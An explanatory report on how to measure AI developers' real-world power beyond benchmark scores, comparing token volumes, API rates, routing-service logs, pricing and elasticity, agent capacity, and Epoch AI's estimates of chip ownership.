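# Measuring AI developers' real-world power: tokens, computing power, revenue, adoption and agent work

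## What an AI developer's power consists of, and why benchmarks do not measure it

AI developers are companies that train AI models and then use them, sell access to them or give them away. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the highest capability available. Public comparisons of these companies usually rest on benchmarks, which are tests in which a tester gives every model the same questions or tasks and publishes the scores. A benchmark score shows how well a developer's model does on the test, but not how much work the model does, who relies on it or how much computing power the company can devote to it. Other measures are meant to fill that gap, including the volume of text a company's models process, the chips it runs, its revenue, its customers and the work its AI agents finish.

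Several terms recur in these measures. Language models read and write text in tokens, units often shorter than a word, and developers bill most use by the token. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, for instance, costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a release note from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, as distinct from training it. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, and run the model on their own machines.

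### A working definition of power

One workable definition of power for comparing AI developers is how much a developer can bring about in the world through its own and other people's use of its models.

A developer's own use of its models is easy to overlook because no customer pays for it. A developer can use its models for its own software and research, and some do so heavily. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, points to rapidly rising internal spending on AI coding at OpenAI. Other people's use also counts towards the developer's power, because the developer sets the price, decides who gets access, shapes how the model behaves and can withdraw it. A company loses much of that control once it publishes a model's weights. People who run a downloaded model owe its developer nothing, and the developer may not know they exist, so heavy use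 of an open-weight model is weaker evidence of its developer's power than equal use of a closed one.

The definition covers what a developer can do, so a company's idle chips count towards its power because it can switch them on. The definition excludes influence that does not come through models, such as lobbying.

An indicator of power can track resources, throughput, take-up or effects. Resources are what a developer has to work with, such as chips and cash. Throughput is the volume its models handle, in tokens or tasks. Take-up is who uses the models, such as paying companies or government agencies. Effects are the resulting changes in the work completed or the decisions made. Suppose a developer rents 1,000 chips (resources), which process 50 billion tokens a day (throughput) for 300 insurance companies (take-up). The insurers now settle ten million claims a month without a clerk, and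 refuse some that a clerk would have paid (effects).

Effects are closest to the definition of power but are the hardest to observe. Chips are easier for outsiders to count, but they are the furthest from the definition, and any step between chips and effects can fail. Chips can sit idle, tokens can go into answers nobody reads, and an insurer can pay for licences that its staff ignore.

A count of chips indicates throughput fairly well when demand is high enough to keep the chips busy. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated trends in the world's inference capacity and found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. While that continues, few useful chips should sit idle. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, leave open the possibility that there will instead be too little paid work for all the agents, in which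 case a chip count would overstate how much work the chips' owner gets done.

### What a benchmark holds fixed

A capability benchmark compares models, so a good tester tries to keep everything else the same. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes testing every model under identical conditions with consistent prompts. The company's Intelligence Index averages nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science, and a general category that includes factual knowledge. In the test with office projects, an agent gets up to 500 steps per task and no internet connection. In the test that simulates routine work across business software, it gets up to 50 steps. Models that do not reason at length before answering may write at most 16,384 tokens, while reasoning models may write up to the maximum their developers allow.

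Scoring follows the same logic. On most of the tests the model must be right on its first attempt, a rule known as pass@1. Some tests put each question to the model three or five times, but the tester then takes an average. If *p* is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the score over *k* attempts is

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ) / *k*

More attempts make this figure more precise but do not raise it. A developer with enough chips to run ten copies of its model would get the same score as one with enough for ten million, which is the right result for a test of models.

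Artificial Analysis also publishes the cost per task, which is closer to a measure of volume. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, scores 57 on the index, the same as the company's earlier flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. The same money buys between six and seven times as many attempts. On a separate index for coding agents, Artificial Analysis scored Gemini 4 Neon at 59, at $6.86 a task, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 58, at $15.47 a task. These prices show how much work a customer's dollar buys, but how much customers spend and how many tasks the developer could serve at once remain unknown.

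### Equal scores, a hundredfold difference in copies

Li and Bye estimate how many agents the world's future chips could support by multiplying the number of chips by the number of agents each chip can run at once. They count one continuously running session of a model as one agent. The same calculation works for a single company. The table applies it to two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, whose models get the same score. All the numbers in the table are invented.

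| Invented figures | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks the model gets right | 60% | 60% |
| Chips available for inference | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Agents per chip | 10 | 2 |
| Agents running at once | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Tasks attempted per day, at 30 minutes each | 480 million | 4.8 million |
| Tasks done correctly per day | 288 million | 2.88 million |

Alder has twenty times as many chips as Birch and runs five times as many agents on each, so it runs a hundred times as many agents in total, a difference that no benchmark would measure. If Birch then trained a much better model that got 90% of the tasks right, it would lead the benchmark by thirty points but complete only 4.32 million tasks a day, about one sixty-seventh of Alder's total.

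Real models differ by more than fivefold in how many agents they can run per chip. Li and Bye estimate that the hardware they expect from 2025 through 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same hardware could match about 8 billion, or 11 to 57 times as many. (An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, a little over four times a 40-hour job.) Chips also differ in how many agents they can run per unit of raw computing capacity. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* calculates, from chip sales and an index of how fast each chip serves models, that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

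The example's weakness is that it assumes tasks that both models can do and that divide easily among copies. If a model can't do a task at all, running a hundred times as many copies may not help. It is also unclear how much many agents can achieve that one cannot. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will dramatically increase what AI can do. If so, Alder's ten million copies would complete a great deal of ordinary work but make little progress on the hardest problems, where Birch's better model might succeed. Benchmark scores are therefore still useful because they help show which tasks a model can do, whereas the number of copies affects how many of those tasks get done.

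### Tests built from real paid work

The best known of the more realistic tests is the Remote Labor Index, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety created with the data company Scale AI. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of human work, worth over $140,000. An agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Three evaluators vote on each project and the majority decides. Scale Labs, which publishes one of the leaderboards, reports a 94.4% rate of agreement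 among evaluators.

An automation rate is much closer to measuring an effect than an exam score is, but it is still a share of a fixed set of projects. A rate of 40% would mean 96 acceptable projects out of 240, whether the developer could take on 240 such projects a year or 240 million. The 240 projects amount to about three years of one person's full-time work.

Realistic tests do correct a different error, which is that ordinary benchmarks overstate how well models do real work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The paper gives several reasons for the overstatement: testers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, they often calibrate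 tests against earlier AI instead of human performance, and developers sometimes train models to the test. Newer models also fell short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two with the highest benchmark scores, met the standard for an Epoch employee.

### The benchmark ranking in late 2026

Those two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, lead both of the broad indexes that combine many tests, the Intelligence Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To produce the ECI, Epoch AI fits results from many benchmarks together, infers from overlapping results how hard each benchmark is, and gives more weight to the most informative ones. Epoch chose an arbitrary scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores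 are meaningful. When the index began, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it set a record of 174, five points above the previous high (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6.2 Astra followed about a week later and scored roughly the same. The nearest figure for Google is from October, when *The Epoch Brief* reported a score of 166 for the older Gemini 4 Argon (Mantell and Stewart 2026).

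| Developer | Leading model | ECI | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | First |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Roughly level with Fable 5.2 | Second, about 62 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 166 for Gemini 4 Argon, in October | Third, 61 |

Which model ranks first depends on the task and changes over time. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but called it bad at software engineering. An overall score can also hide such differences. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) found that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall ECI and in mathematics but trailed it by three points in software engineering. Leads are also usually short, so a benchmark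 ranking should include its date. GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted little more than three months, by Epoch AI's count.

Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models do. If so, the index understates how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

### Four questions to put to any measure

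Figures on volume and dependence come from company announcements, securities filings, surveys and outside estimates. They are harder to compare than benchmark results, since benchmarks at least have published rules. For any of these figures, it helps to ask what it counts, who reports it, which entity it covers, and how it could rise without the developer's power rising.

Figures with the same name can count different things. A token total may include the tokens a model reads, those it writes, or both, and a token written by Gemini 4 Neon costs five times as much as one it reads. A count of "agents" may refer to sessions running at the moment, as it does for Li and Bye, or to accounts opened at any time in the past.

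Developers choose which figures to publish, so it matters who reports them. Epoch AI acknowledges that companies may cherry-pick the benchmark results in their own reports, and offsets this by running tests itself and collecting independent leaderboards. Few such checks exist for a company's token count. An outside estimate avoids the company's motive to flatter itself, but usually has a wider margin of error.

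When a lab belongs to a larger company, an accurate figure for the parent company can still be a poor measure of the lab. Google DeepMind, for example, is part of Google, whose chips also serve its other businesses and its cloud customers.

The number of tokens a developer's models write can rise while its power stays the same. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon writes about 15% more tokens per task than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, and scores one point higher on the Intelligence Index. If every Carbon customer switched to Neon and brought the same tasks, Google's models would write about 15% more tokens for them while doing hardly any more work. Google would also earn less from those customers for slightly better work, because Neon's prices per token are 25% lower and it costs customers about 17% less per task.

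## Tokens served: company announcements and the logs of routing services

Token counts are the most direct public evidence of how much text a developer's models handle. Developers announce totals at conferences and in calls with investors. Routing services, which pass customers' requests to many developers' models, publish usage shares from their own logs. The announcements cover far more traffic, but each developer decides what to include. A routing service counts every developer's tokens the same way, but only for the customers who use it.

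### Google's totals

Google has announced how many tokens it processes each month across all its products. Tunguz (2025), in *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*, quotes its figures of 480 trillion in May 2025 and over 980 trillion in July. Pichai (2025), Google's chief executive, told investors that the total had passed 1,300 trillion by October. Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, reported 3,200 trillion shortly after Google's developer conference in May 2026, up from 9.7 trillion two years earlier.

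The total therefore grew about fiftyfold in the first of those two years and just under sevenfold in the second. In the second year, it doubled in the two months to July 2025, rose by a third in the three months to October, and then grew by an average of about 14% a month until May 2026.

Google also reports a narrower figure, the number of tokens a minute that customers use through its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to its models without anyone opening a Google product. The rate was 7 billion in October 2025 and over 10 billion by Google's *Q4 earnings call*. It reached about 22 billion in July 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) and nearly 32 billion in October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Over a 30-day month, which has 43,200 minutes, 7 billion tokens a minute is about 302 trillion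 tokens.

| When Google announced it | All products, per month | Customers' API use, per minute | The same API rate, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | – | – |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | – | – |
| October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion | 7 billion | 302 trillion |
| Fourth-quarter 2025 results | – | 10 billion | 432 trillion |
| First-quarter 2026 results | – | 16 billion | 691 trillion |
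| Shortly after the May 2026 conference | 3.2 quadrillion | 19 billion | 821 trillion |
| July 2026 | – | 22 billion | 950 trillion |
| October 2026 | – | Nearly 32 billion | 1.38 quadrillion |

In October 2026, Google's customers used more tokens through its API than all Google products had processed a year earlier. API use is probably still a minority of what Google processes. In May 2026 it was about 26% of the total, assuming that the total includes API traffic. The rest must come mostly from Google's own products, such as Search and the Gemini chatbot app. Some also comes from Google's programmers, who used more than 3 trillion tokens a day in its developer tools, according to Alphabet. That is about 90 trillion a month, or 3% of the total, and Alphabet said the number was doubling every few weeks.

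### Comparing like with like

Suppose someone wants to know whether Google or OpenAI handled more text in October 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that the company processed over 6 billion tokens a minute on its API, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI — Monthly API Calls*. Aubakirova and Midha (2025), in *State of AI*, give the same volume as about 8.6 trillion a day. Over 30 days it comes to roughly 259 trillion. Dividing Google's announced total by this figure gives

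1,300 trillion / 259 trillion ≈ 5.0

On this calculation Google handled five times as much text as OpenAI. But Google's total includes Search, the Gemini app and everything else the company runs, while OpenAI's figure leaves out ChatGPT, its most widely used product. Google's API rate for the same month allows a comparison of the same kind of traffic:

302 trillion / 259 trillion ≈ 1.17

Google's lead shrinks from fivefold to 17%. Rounding could account for some of that, since Altman's figure was "over" 6 billion.

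OpenAI (2026) reported more than 15 billion API tokens a minute on 31 March. Some weeks later, Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) put Google's rate at more than 16 billion. Google's figure is about 7% higher, but OpenAI's had been growing by about 17% a month since October. At that pace, OpenAI would have reached 16 billion within two weeks, before Google gave its number, so the two figures don't show which company was ahead that spring. Comparing Google's 32 billion in October 2026 with OpenAI's 15 billion in March would be even less reliable, because much of the gap would reflect seven months of growth.

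The API rates may not cover exactly the same kinds of use either. Google has described its rate as direct API use by customers. OpenAI refers only to "our APIs", so it is unclear whether its rate includes its own coding agent or the use of its models through Microsoft's cloud.

Microsoft's figures are older, and at least one commentator has misread them. In April 2025 the company reported over 100 trillion tokens in a quarter on Foundry, its service for building software on AI models, including a record 50 trillion in the latest month. Fifty trillion a month is about 1.7 trillion a day. Tunguz mistakes that daily figure for a monthly one, divides it by 30 again, and concludes that Google handled 574 times as many tokens as Foundry. The correct ratio is about 20. That ratio still compares all of Google's products in July with one Microsoft service several months earlier. Foundry also carries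 other companies' models, including OpenAI's, so its volume is a poor measure of Microsoft as a developer.

None of these announcements covers Anthropic or any developer in China, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, so they can't support a world ranking.

### What raises a token count

A developer's token count can rise for several reasons that have little to do with how much useful work its models do.

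Reasoning can raise token counts even when customers ask no more questions. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users see little or none of this text. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google reasoning model, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. A customer who switched models and kept asking the same questions would appear about 17 times as active. The extra tokens may well have improved the answers, but a token count doesn't measure answer quality.

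Agents raise the count further because they keep re-reading. At each step an agent typically reads the instructions, the files it has opened and the results of all its earlier steps. If it starts with *c* tokens of text and each step adds *d* more, then over *n* steps it reads

*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in total. Suppose an agent fixing a bug starts with 10,000 tokens, adds 2,000 at each step and takes 20 steps. It reads 580,000 tokens, although the text in front of it at the last step is only 48,000 tokens long. If the bug takes 40 steps instead of 20, the total rises to 1.96 million, more than three times as many. A clumsy agent that wanders before it finds the bug therefore adds far more to its developer's count than one that goes straight to it.

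This kind of traffic is now a large part of the whole, at least on the routing service that the web-hosting company Vercel runs. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, requests in which the model called a tool carried 58.9% of tokens in April 2026, up from 31.6% six months earlier, though they made up only 22.2% of requests. The average request with a tool call was therefore about five times as long as one without. (Vercel gives the ratio as 2.6, which compares tool-call requests with the average of all requests.)

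Most of the text an agent re-reads has not changed since the previous step. Developers can store the processed form of this text and reuse it, which is called caching. Cached input takes less computing and customers pay less for it, but a raw token count weights it the same as new text. In the bug example, 532,000 of the 580,000 tokens are repeats.

Better engineering can reduce the number of tokens an agent writes while improving its results, so a lower count doesn't necessarily mean the agent is accomplishing less. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), by its finance chief, Sarah Friar, describes changes to how an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol kept its earlier reasoning and managed its context. With the same model, the agent's score on a public set of tasks from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote one-sixth as many tokens.

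Products can also generate text that no one asked for. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, reach more than 2.5 billion people a month, by Alphabet's count. A summary adds to Google's token total even if the user scrolls past it to the links. O'Shei (2026), in *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration*, argues that much of Google's volume comes from the company running Search and office software through its own models. He applies the argument to the rate of 32 billion tokens a minute, but Google has described that series as its customers' API use. The argument fits the total for all products much better.

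Price also affects token counts, because small, cheap models make it affordable to process text that no one would pay a top model to read. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family as Sol, by 80%. A dollar now buys five million input tokens on Luna but only 500,000 on the mid-priced Terra. A company can use Luna to sort every email it receives by topic, which adds a lot of tokens for fairly little benefit.

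A single person can also use more tokens in a month than most of Google's business customers use in a year. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the heaviest user inside OpenAI goes through about 100 billion tokens a month. According to Pichai's July figures, a little over 2,000 of Google's business customers had used more than 100 billion tokens in a year.

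### Computing effort or use?

The Decoder, a news site about AI, called Google's figure of 1.3 quadrillion tokens "mostly window dressing". It argued that the total reflects how much computing Google does, not how much people use the models or benefit from them. It attributed most of the growth to reasoning models, and said Google probably includes video, images and audio in the total without reporting them separately.

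The figures are consistent with this explanation. Google's total grew more than twentyfold in the year to October 2025. If Google had moved all its traffic to a model that used 17 times as many tokens per request, the switch alone would have produced most of that growth. Google moved only some of its traffic, and people also asked more questions. Pichai told investors that queries in the Gemini app had tripled since the previous quarter, and that US queries in AI Mode, the conversational version of Search, had doubled over the quarter. Both increases were much larger than the rise in Google's token total, which was about a third between July and October. The published totals are not enough to work out how much of the whole year's increase came from new demand and how much from longer reasoning.

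Computing effort is also useful to measure in itself. Alphabet told investors in 2026 that demand for its AI services exceeded what it could supply. A company in that position has little idle capacity, so the number of tokens it serves gives some idea of its total capacity. Google could also switch chips from summarising searches to running agents, and what a developer could do with its models is part of its power. On this view, a token total that includes many unread summaries overstates the present effects of Google's models but still indicates how much computing power the company could put to other uses.

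Token counts are also an unreliable measure of computing. A large model needs much more hardware than a small one to write the same sentence. Costs also fall quickly. Alphabet said it had cut the cost of serving Gemini by 78% during 2025. If that means the cost per token, the same budget would have paid for about four and a half times as many tokens at the end of the year as at the beginning. A rising total can therefore come from more chips, better software or smaller models, and only the extra chips would show up in an estimate of Google's hardware.

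Friar proposes measuring what a successful result costs, including retries and the time people spend checking, instead of counting tokens. Her point is good, although it also suits a company that sells expensive models, which look better when buyers count the cost of failed attempts. The measure is hard for outsiders to apply because they can't see which results succeeded.

### How routing services count

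A customer of a routing service sends all its requests to one address and specifies which model should answer each. The service forwards each request to the model's developer or to another company that hosts the model, returns the answer, and records the number of tokens sent and received and what they cost. Because the same logs cover every model, the service can compare developers without relying on what they choose to announce.

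OpenRouter is the best-known source of such data. Aubakirova and Midha, writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced a study of more than 100 trillion tokens that had passed through it. At the end of 2025, more than five million developers used the service, which offered over 300 models from more than 60 providers and handled over a trillion tokens a day.

OpenRouter's traffic provides a lot of text to study, but it is a small part of the market. OpenAI's API handled more than eight times as much per day in October 2025, and Google's about ten times as much. Even if all OpenRouter requests had gone to these two companies, they would have made up only about 5% of the companies' combined API traffic.

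The study's main finding was that agentic use was growing faster than any other kind. Prompts were getting longer, and sessions ran to more turns. Coding and creative work accounted for the most tokens, and role-play was common enough that Aubakirova and Midha list its dominance as a question for further research. Open-weight models were gaining share, especially DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models that reason or use tools. Some models kept their users for a long time without leading academic benchmarks. Aubakirova and Midha attribute this to users' preference for a model's personality and conversational style. A developer's rank on OpenRouter can therefore differ from its rank on a benchmark because users value qualities that the benchmark can't measure.

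Vercel's index draws on a different group of customers, more than 200,000 teams that use Vercel's service in their applications and agents. It covers seven months of traffic, to April 2026, and gives each developer's share of tokens and of spending for selected months. Vercel calculates spending by multiplying tokens by the developers' published prices. This lets it include teams that use their own API keys (the codes that identify an account) and pay the developer directly, but it overstates spending by customers with negotiated discounts.

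### Token share and spending share

In Vercel's rankings for April 2026, Google led by tokens and Anthropic led by spending, with nearly three times Google's share of that spending. The last column of the table divides each developer's share of spending by its share of tokens, so a value of 1 means that the developer's average price per token matches the average for the whole service.

| Developer | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Price relative to average |
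|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 38% | 21% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic | 26% | 61% | 2.35 |
| OpenAI | 13% | 12% | 0.92 |

Elon Musk's xAI came fourth by tokens, with 10%. An average token from Anthropic cost more than four times as much as one from Google. Vercel says this is because customers send cheap, fast calls to Google's Gemini Flash and demanding ones to Anthropic's Claude Opus, often from the same application.

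Whether a ranking by tokens or by spending better reflects power depends on what the tokens are used for. Customers choose what to pay for, so spending is some evidence of how much they value the work. Someone who pays four times the price per token presumably expects something that the cheaper model would not deliver. But spending also rises when a developer charges more, and a ranking by spending undervalues a developer whose cheap model does a useful job millions of times a day. Vercel makes this point about open-weight models, which have a small share of spending but a large share of tokens in consumer and software-building uses.

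The differences between business and consumer applications fit the idea that businesses pay for quality. Applications built for businesses accounted for 29.7% of tokens and 40.7% of spending on Vercel, while consumer applications accounted for 62.6% and 43.2%. Spending per token was therefore about twice as high for business applications as for consumer ones. Anthropic's share of tokens also falls from 71% in back-office work to 7% in consumer applications.

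Vercel also argues that customers spend more where wrong answers do more harm, and so pay for stronger models in back-office software, where mistakes can have legal or financial consequences. Its own breakdown does not support this. Back-office agents account for 15% of tokens but only 6% of spending, which makes them cheaper per token than personal assistants, which account for 40% of tokens and 20% of spending. The breakdown, or at least its labels, must also contain an error, since the token shares add up to about 120% and the spending shares to about 80%. The shares by developer and by type of customer look more reliable.

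Both rankings can change within weeks. Google's share of spending on Vercel rose from 8% in March 2026 to 21% in April, and OpenAI's share tripled in the same month after it released new models. Anthropic's lead in spending lasted longer on OpenRouter, where Google did not overtake it until 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). That result covers a single day, so Google's lead may not last.

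Token counts in company announcements can rarely be converted into revenue with any precision. Google said that customers had put 100 trillion tokens through Gemini 4 Neon on its API by 4 December 2026, little more than two weeks after its launch (EconoTimes, *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens*, 2026). At list prices, those tokens would have cost customers $300 million if all were input and $1.5 billion if all were output. Caching and negotiated discounts would lower either figure, so the announcement is consistent with a wide range of sales.

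### The 83% fall in the average price

During 2026 tokens and spending drifted far apart on OpenRouter. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares the weeks of 5 January and 16 November. Paid tokens rose 44-fold, and spending rose 7.6-fold. The average price is spending divided by tokens, so its change follows directly:

7.6 / 44 ≈ 0.173

1 − 0.173 = 0.827, or about 83%

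In November, customers paid an average of about 17 cents for the number of tokens that had cost a dollar in January. Activity measured in tokens therefore grew almost six times as much as activity measured in spending.

The average price can fall even if no developer lowers its prices. For example, a customer might buy a million tokens from an expensive model for $10 in January, then in November buy the same again plus nine million tokens from a cheap model at $1 per million. Its token use would rise tenfold and its spending would rise from $10 to $19, but its average price would fall by 81%, from $10 per million tokens to $1.90. On OpenRouter, prices probably fell while customers also shifted toward cheaper models. Developers did cut prices, as OpenAI did with Luna, and lower prices for small models encourage customers to send them more work. The 83% figure combines the two effects, so it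 doesn't measure how much cheaper any given model became.

EconoTimes also reports how strongly use responded, in the form of a price elasticity. The standard formula for it, with *Q* for tokens and *P* for the average price, is

elasticity = −ln(*Q*₂/*Q*₁) / ln(*P*₂/*P*₁)

At an elasticity of 1, extra use offsets the lower price and spending stays the same, while above 1, spending rises as prices fall. The January and November figures give an elasticity of about 2.2 for the whole period. OpenRouter's own quarterly measure fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth (up to 16 November). In the latest four-week comparison, tokens rose by 39% while spending was flat, which implies an elasticity of almost exactly 1.

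So by late 2026 OpenRouter's customers were buying many more tokens for roughly the same money. The extra tokens may still have been valuable, since cheaper AI can be just as useful as expensive AI, but a token total from November isn't directly comparable with one from January. The elasticity also doesn't show that lower prices caused the rise in use. New customers joined, better models came out and agents spread during the same months, all of which would have raised use even at constant prices.

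### Customers the logs leave out

OpenRouter's 2026 figures exclude free models, customers who bring their own API keys, traffic from resellers and OpenRouter's internal accounts. The largest exclusion by far is everything people buy directly from a developer, including subscriptions. A bank with a contract for Claude, or a programmer who pays OpenAI a monthly fee for its coding agent, does not need a routing service and so does not appear in its logs.

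Customers who use routing services tend to be those who want to switch models easily. Vercel's largest users, teams with more than ten million requests a month, regularly used 35 different models on average. Vercel says these teams can switch developers almost as easily as changing a setting, and can move their traffic within hours if a provider raises its prices or has an outage. A developer has less power over these customers than over those who have built their business around a single model. They also respond quickly to new releases and price cuts, so developers' shares on a routing service probably swing more than their shares of the market as a whole.

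Ordinary chatbot users are missing too, apart from those who use an application built on a routing service. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in March 2026, and Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October. Neither company's API rate includes them. Rijo cites figures from the measurement firm Comscore on how Americans divided their prompts among seven AI assistants. ChatGPT's share fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not disclose the size of its panel or a margin of error. Counting prompts also differs from counting tokens, because a short question counts as much as a request to summarise a book. Still, OpenAI led this ranking comfortably in June, two months after it took 13% of tokens on Vercel.

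A developer's own use rarely reaches the logs either. The OpenAI employee who uses 100 billion tokens a month sends them to the company's own models on its own systems. Friar reports that Codex, the company's coding agent, now accounts for 99.8% of the tokens that models write for its staff each week. Internal use is some of the most consequential use of AI because it goes into building the next models, but the public learns of it only when a company discloses it.

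### Open-weight models on private hardware

Developers have records of most of the missing customers, since they know how many tokens they bill or serve to their own staff. But a company that runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model sends the model's developer neither requests nor payment. Only the company running the model has a complete log. These companies have no reason to publish their logs, and no one adds them up.

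Part of this use is visible when companies rent open-weight models from a hosting service. One such service, Together AI, said in September 2025 that it was processing 2 trillion tokens a day with open models. Tunguz used this figure to roughly estimate open models' share of all inference. He assumed 33 trillion tokens a day each for Google and Microsoft's cloud, 5 trillion each for OpenAI and Anthropic, and 2 trillion each for Together and five similar companies, for a total of 88 trillion. He put the share of open models at about 1.9%.

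That result counts only the 5% of Google's tokens that Tunguz assumes come from its own open models. It leaves out Together's 2 trillion tokens, all of which come from open models, and the 10 trillion he assigned to the five similar companies. If those companies also serve only open models, the open total is 13.65 trillion and the share is about 16%, eight times his figure. Tunguz says that the numbers are very rough and that his figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are pure guesses. Even a careful version of this estimate would include only hosted use of open-weight models.

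Downloads are the usual substitute for token counts, but a poor one. Google's open Gemma models had passed 900 million downloads by July 2026, according to Pichai. Some of those copies probably never ran, and automated systems often download the same model again each time they start. Other copies may be serving thousands of people. If a hospital group downloaded Gemma once and used it to process a trillion tokens of medical notes over a year, Google's download count would rise by one and its token totals would not change. If the hospitals instead sent the same notes to Gemini through Google's cloud, they would join the nearly 500 customers that Pichai said had each passed a trillion tokens in a year.

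## Computing power owned and used: estimates from electricity, chips and spending

Developers rarely publish full records of the tokens they serve, but there is other evidence of their computing power. Chipmakers report their sales, some developers disclose how much electricity their data centres can draw, and news outlets report what developers pay for cloud services. Epoch AI uses this evidence to maintain two public datasets. AI Chip Owners estimates which companies own the world's AI chips. AI Chip Users estimates how much computing power five frontier developers have for their own research, training and inference, whether they own or rent the chips.

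Both datasets count chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). The conversion divides each chip's rated speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which can perform up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A TPUv7, one of the AI chips that Google designs for itself, counts as about 2.3 H100e. The unit does not reflect differences in memory and software. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, which usually depends on how fast a chip can calculate. Running a finished model often depends more on how fast data can move in and out of memory, so H100e is a rougher guide to how many customers a developer could serve.

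### How chip sales become owners' totals

Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI computing power but does not publish how many chips each customer buys. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates this starting from Nvidia's statements to investors that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and, in some of the statements, Meta. Estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia help divide that revenue among the companies. They attribute about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024 to Microsoft, 9.5% to Meta, and 7% each to Amazon and Google. Data-centre products brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so dividing by 0.88 gives each company's share of data-centre revenue as 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta, and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

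Capital spending provides a check. If Meta had still accounted for only 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have taken a shrinking share of Meta's capital spending, in a year when AI was presumably driving that spending up. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. Large buyers also get discounts of roughly 5% to 10%, so their money buys more chips than their share of revenue suggests. If hyperscalers account for a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, the number of chips they receive per dollar, relative to the average customer, is

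(1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*)

With *h* at one half, this raises their chip counts by 3% to 6%.

Other chips are easier to assign to owners. Google's TPUs all go to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese companies as a group. Most of AMD's chips go to Meta and Microsoft, though this is based on one firm's estimate for 2024, which Epoch AI extends to 2025 with wide error margins.

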